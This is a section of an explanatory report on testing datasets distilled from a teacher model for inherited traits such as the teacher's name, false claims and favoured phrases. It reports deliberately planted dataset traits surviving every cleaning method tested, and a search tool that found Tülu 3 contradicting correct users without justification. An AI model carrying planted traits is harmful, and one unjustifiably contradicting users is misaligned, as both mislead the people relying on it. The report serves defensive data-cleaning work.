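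To find the divergence tokens to mask, developers must compare the teacher with a version that lacks the trait, which most of them don't have. This comparison is easy in an experiment, where the researchers created the trait themselves, but hard for someone who has bought or downloaded another company's text and does not know what to look for.

Choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's is the easiest precaution and a sensible default, but it does not stop traits from passing through ordinary prose. None of these steps reliably protects against sabotage. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that traits deliberately planted in a dataset survived all 11 cleaning methods they tested.

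### Testing a cleaned dataset

The most direct test of a cleaned dataset is to train a small student on it. The developer also needs at least two other copies of the same base model, one trained on the teacher's original answers and one on answers that people wrote to the same prompts. If $r$ is how often a student shows some trace, such as the teacher's name, the share that cleaning removed is

$$\frac{r_{\text{original}}-r_{\text{cleaned}}}{r_{\text{original}}-r_{\text{human}}}.$$

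The July 2026 experiment on names shows why cleaning should be judged against a model trained on people's answers. An OLMo 3 base model claimed to be GPT in 25.6% of its answers before fine-tuning, 45.5% after training on people's answers and 70.5% after training on GPT-4o's. If further cleaning of GPT-4o's answers reduced the last figure to 50.5%, it would remove 20 of the 25 percentage points that came from GPT-4o, or 80%. If the baseline were the model before fine-tuning, the same cleaning would seem to remove only 45% of the increase, because training on assistant answers makes this model claim to be GPT more often even when people wrote them.

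Testers need many answers to detect small differences between students. To distinguish 50.5% from 45.5% with the usual 95% confidence, they need about 770 independent answers from each student, and repeated answers to one question are not independent. Rare traces are also hard to rule out. A student that never gives the teacher's name in 320 answers could still give it almost 1% of the time. Training each student several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

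The tests should cover each kind of inheritance separately:

- identity questions in several languages, with no system prompt
- a list of the teacher's known false claims
- words and phrases that were not on the developer's banned list, since new favourites may have replaced the old ones
- harmless requests that sound dangerous
- choices between achieving a goal and avoiding a risk

A developer who has the students' probabilities can also calculate the reference-based score on fresh text from the teacher. The student trained on human answers is a good reference model because it started from the same base and learned the same task. A high score for the student trained on the cleaned data would suggest that the cleaning missed some of the teacher's traces.

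The small student should belong to the same family as the final model, or it may fail to pick up hidden traits that the final model would. Even if the small student shows no traces of the teacher, the final model still could, because larger OLMo and Qwen models took on their teachers' names more readily than smaller ones did.

The OLMo 3 team already runs similar experiments to choose its data. It trained one model on 100,000 basic reasoning examples and others on the same examples plus up to 100,000 from each additional source, then compared their skills. The same design could measure a teacher's traces as cleaning steps are added one at a time, to show which steps are worth the effort.

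Another of the team's methods helps separate style from content. The researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model very lightly on about 5% of a chat dataset and noted which tokens became much more probable. These tokens mostly reflected the format and style of chat, so the team ignored them when judging how well other models predicted the data. Someone looking for a teacher's traces could instead examine those tokens first, since they show what a model learns earliest from the dataset.

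All these tests look for traces the developer has already thought of. Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF to find unexpected behaviour. It describes prompts by simple attributes, such as "asks for a yes or no answer", and has a model write several hundred new prompts that each combine up to five attributes. A second model scores the student's answers for a general kind of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. The next round favours the attributes that led to the worst answers, and the search usually settles within 5 to 15 rounds. In a run on Tülu 3, 85% of the final prompts led the model to contradict the user without justification. A developer could run the same search on the student trained on the cleaned data and the one trained on human answers, then look in the teacher's text for the source of failures that only the first student has.
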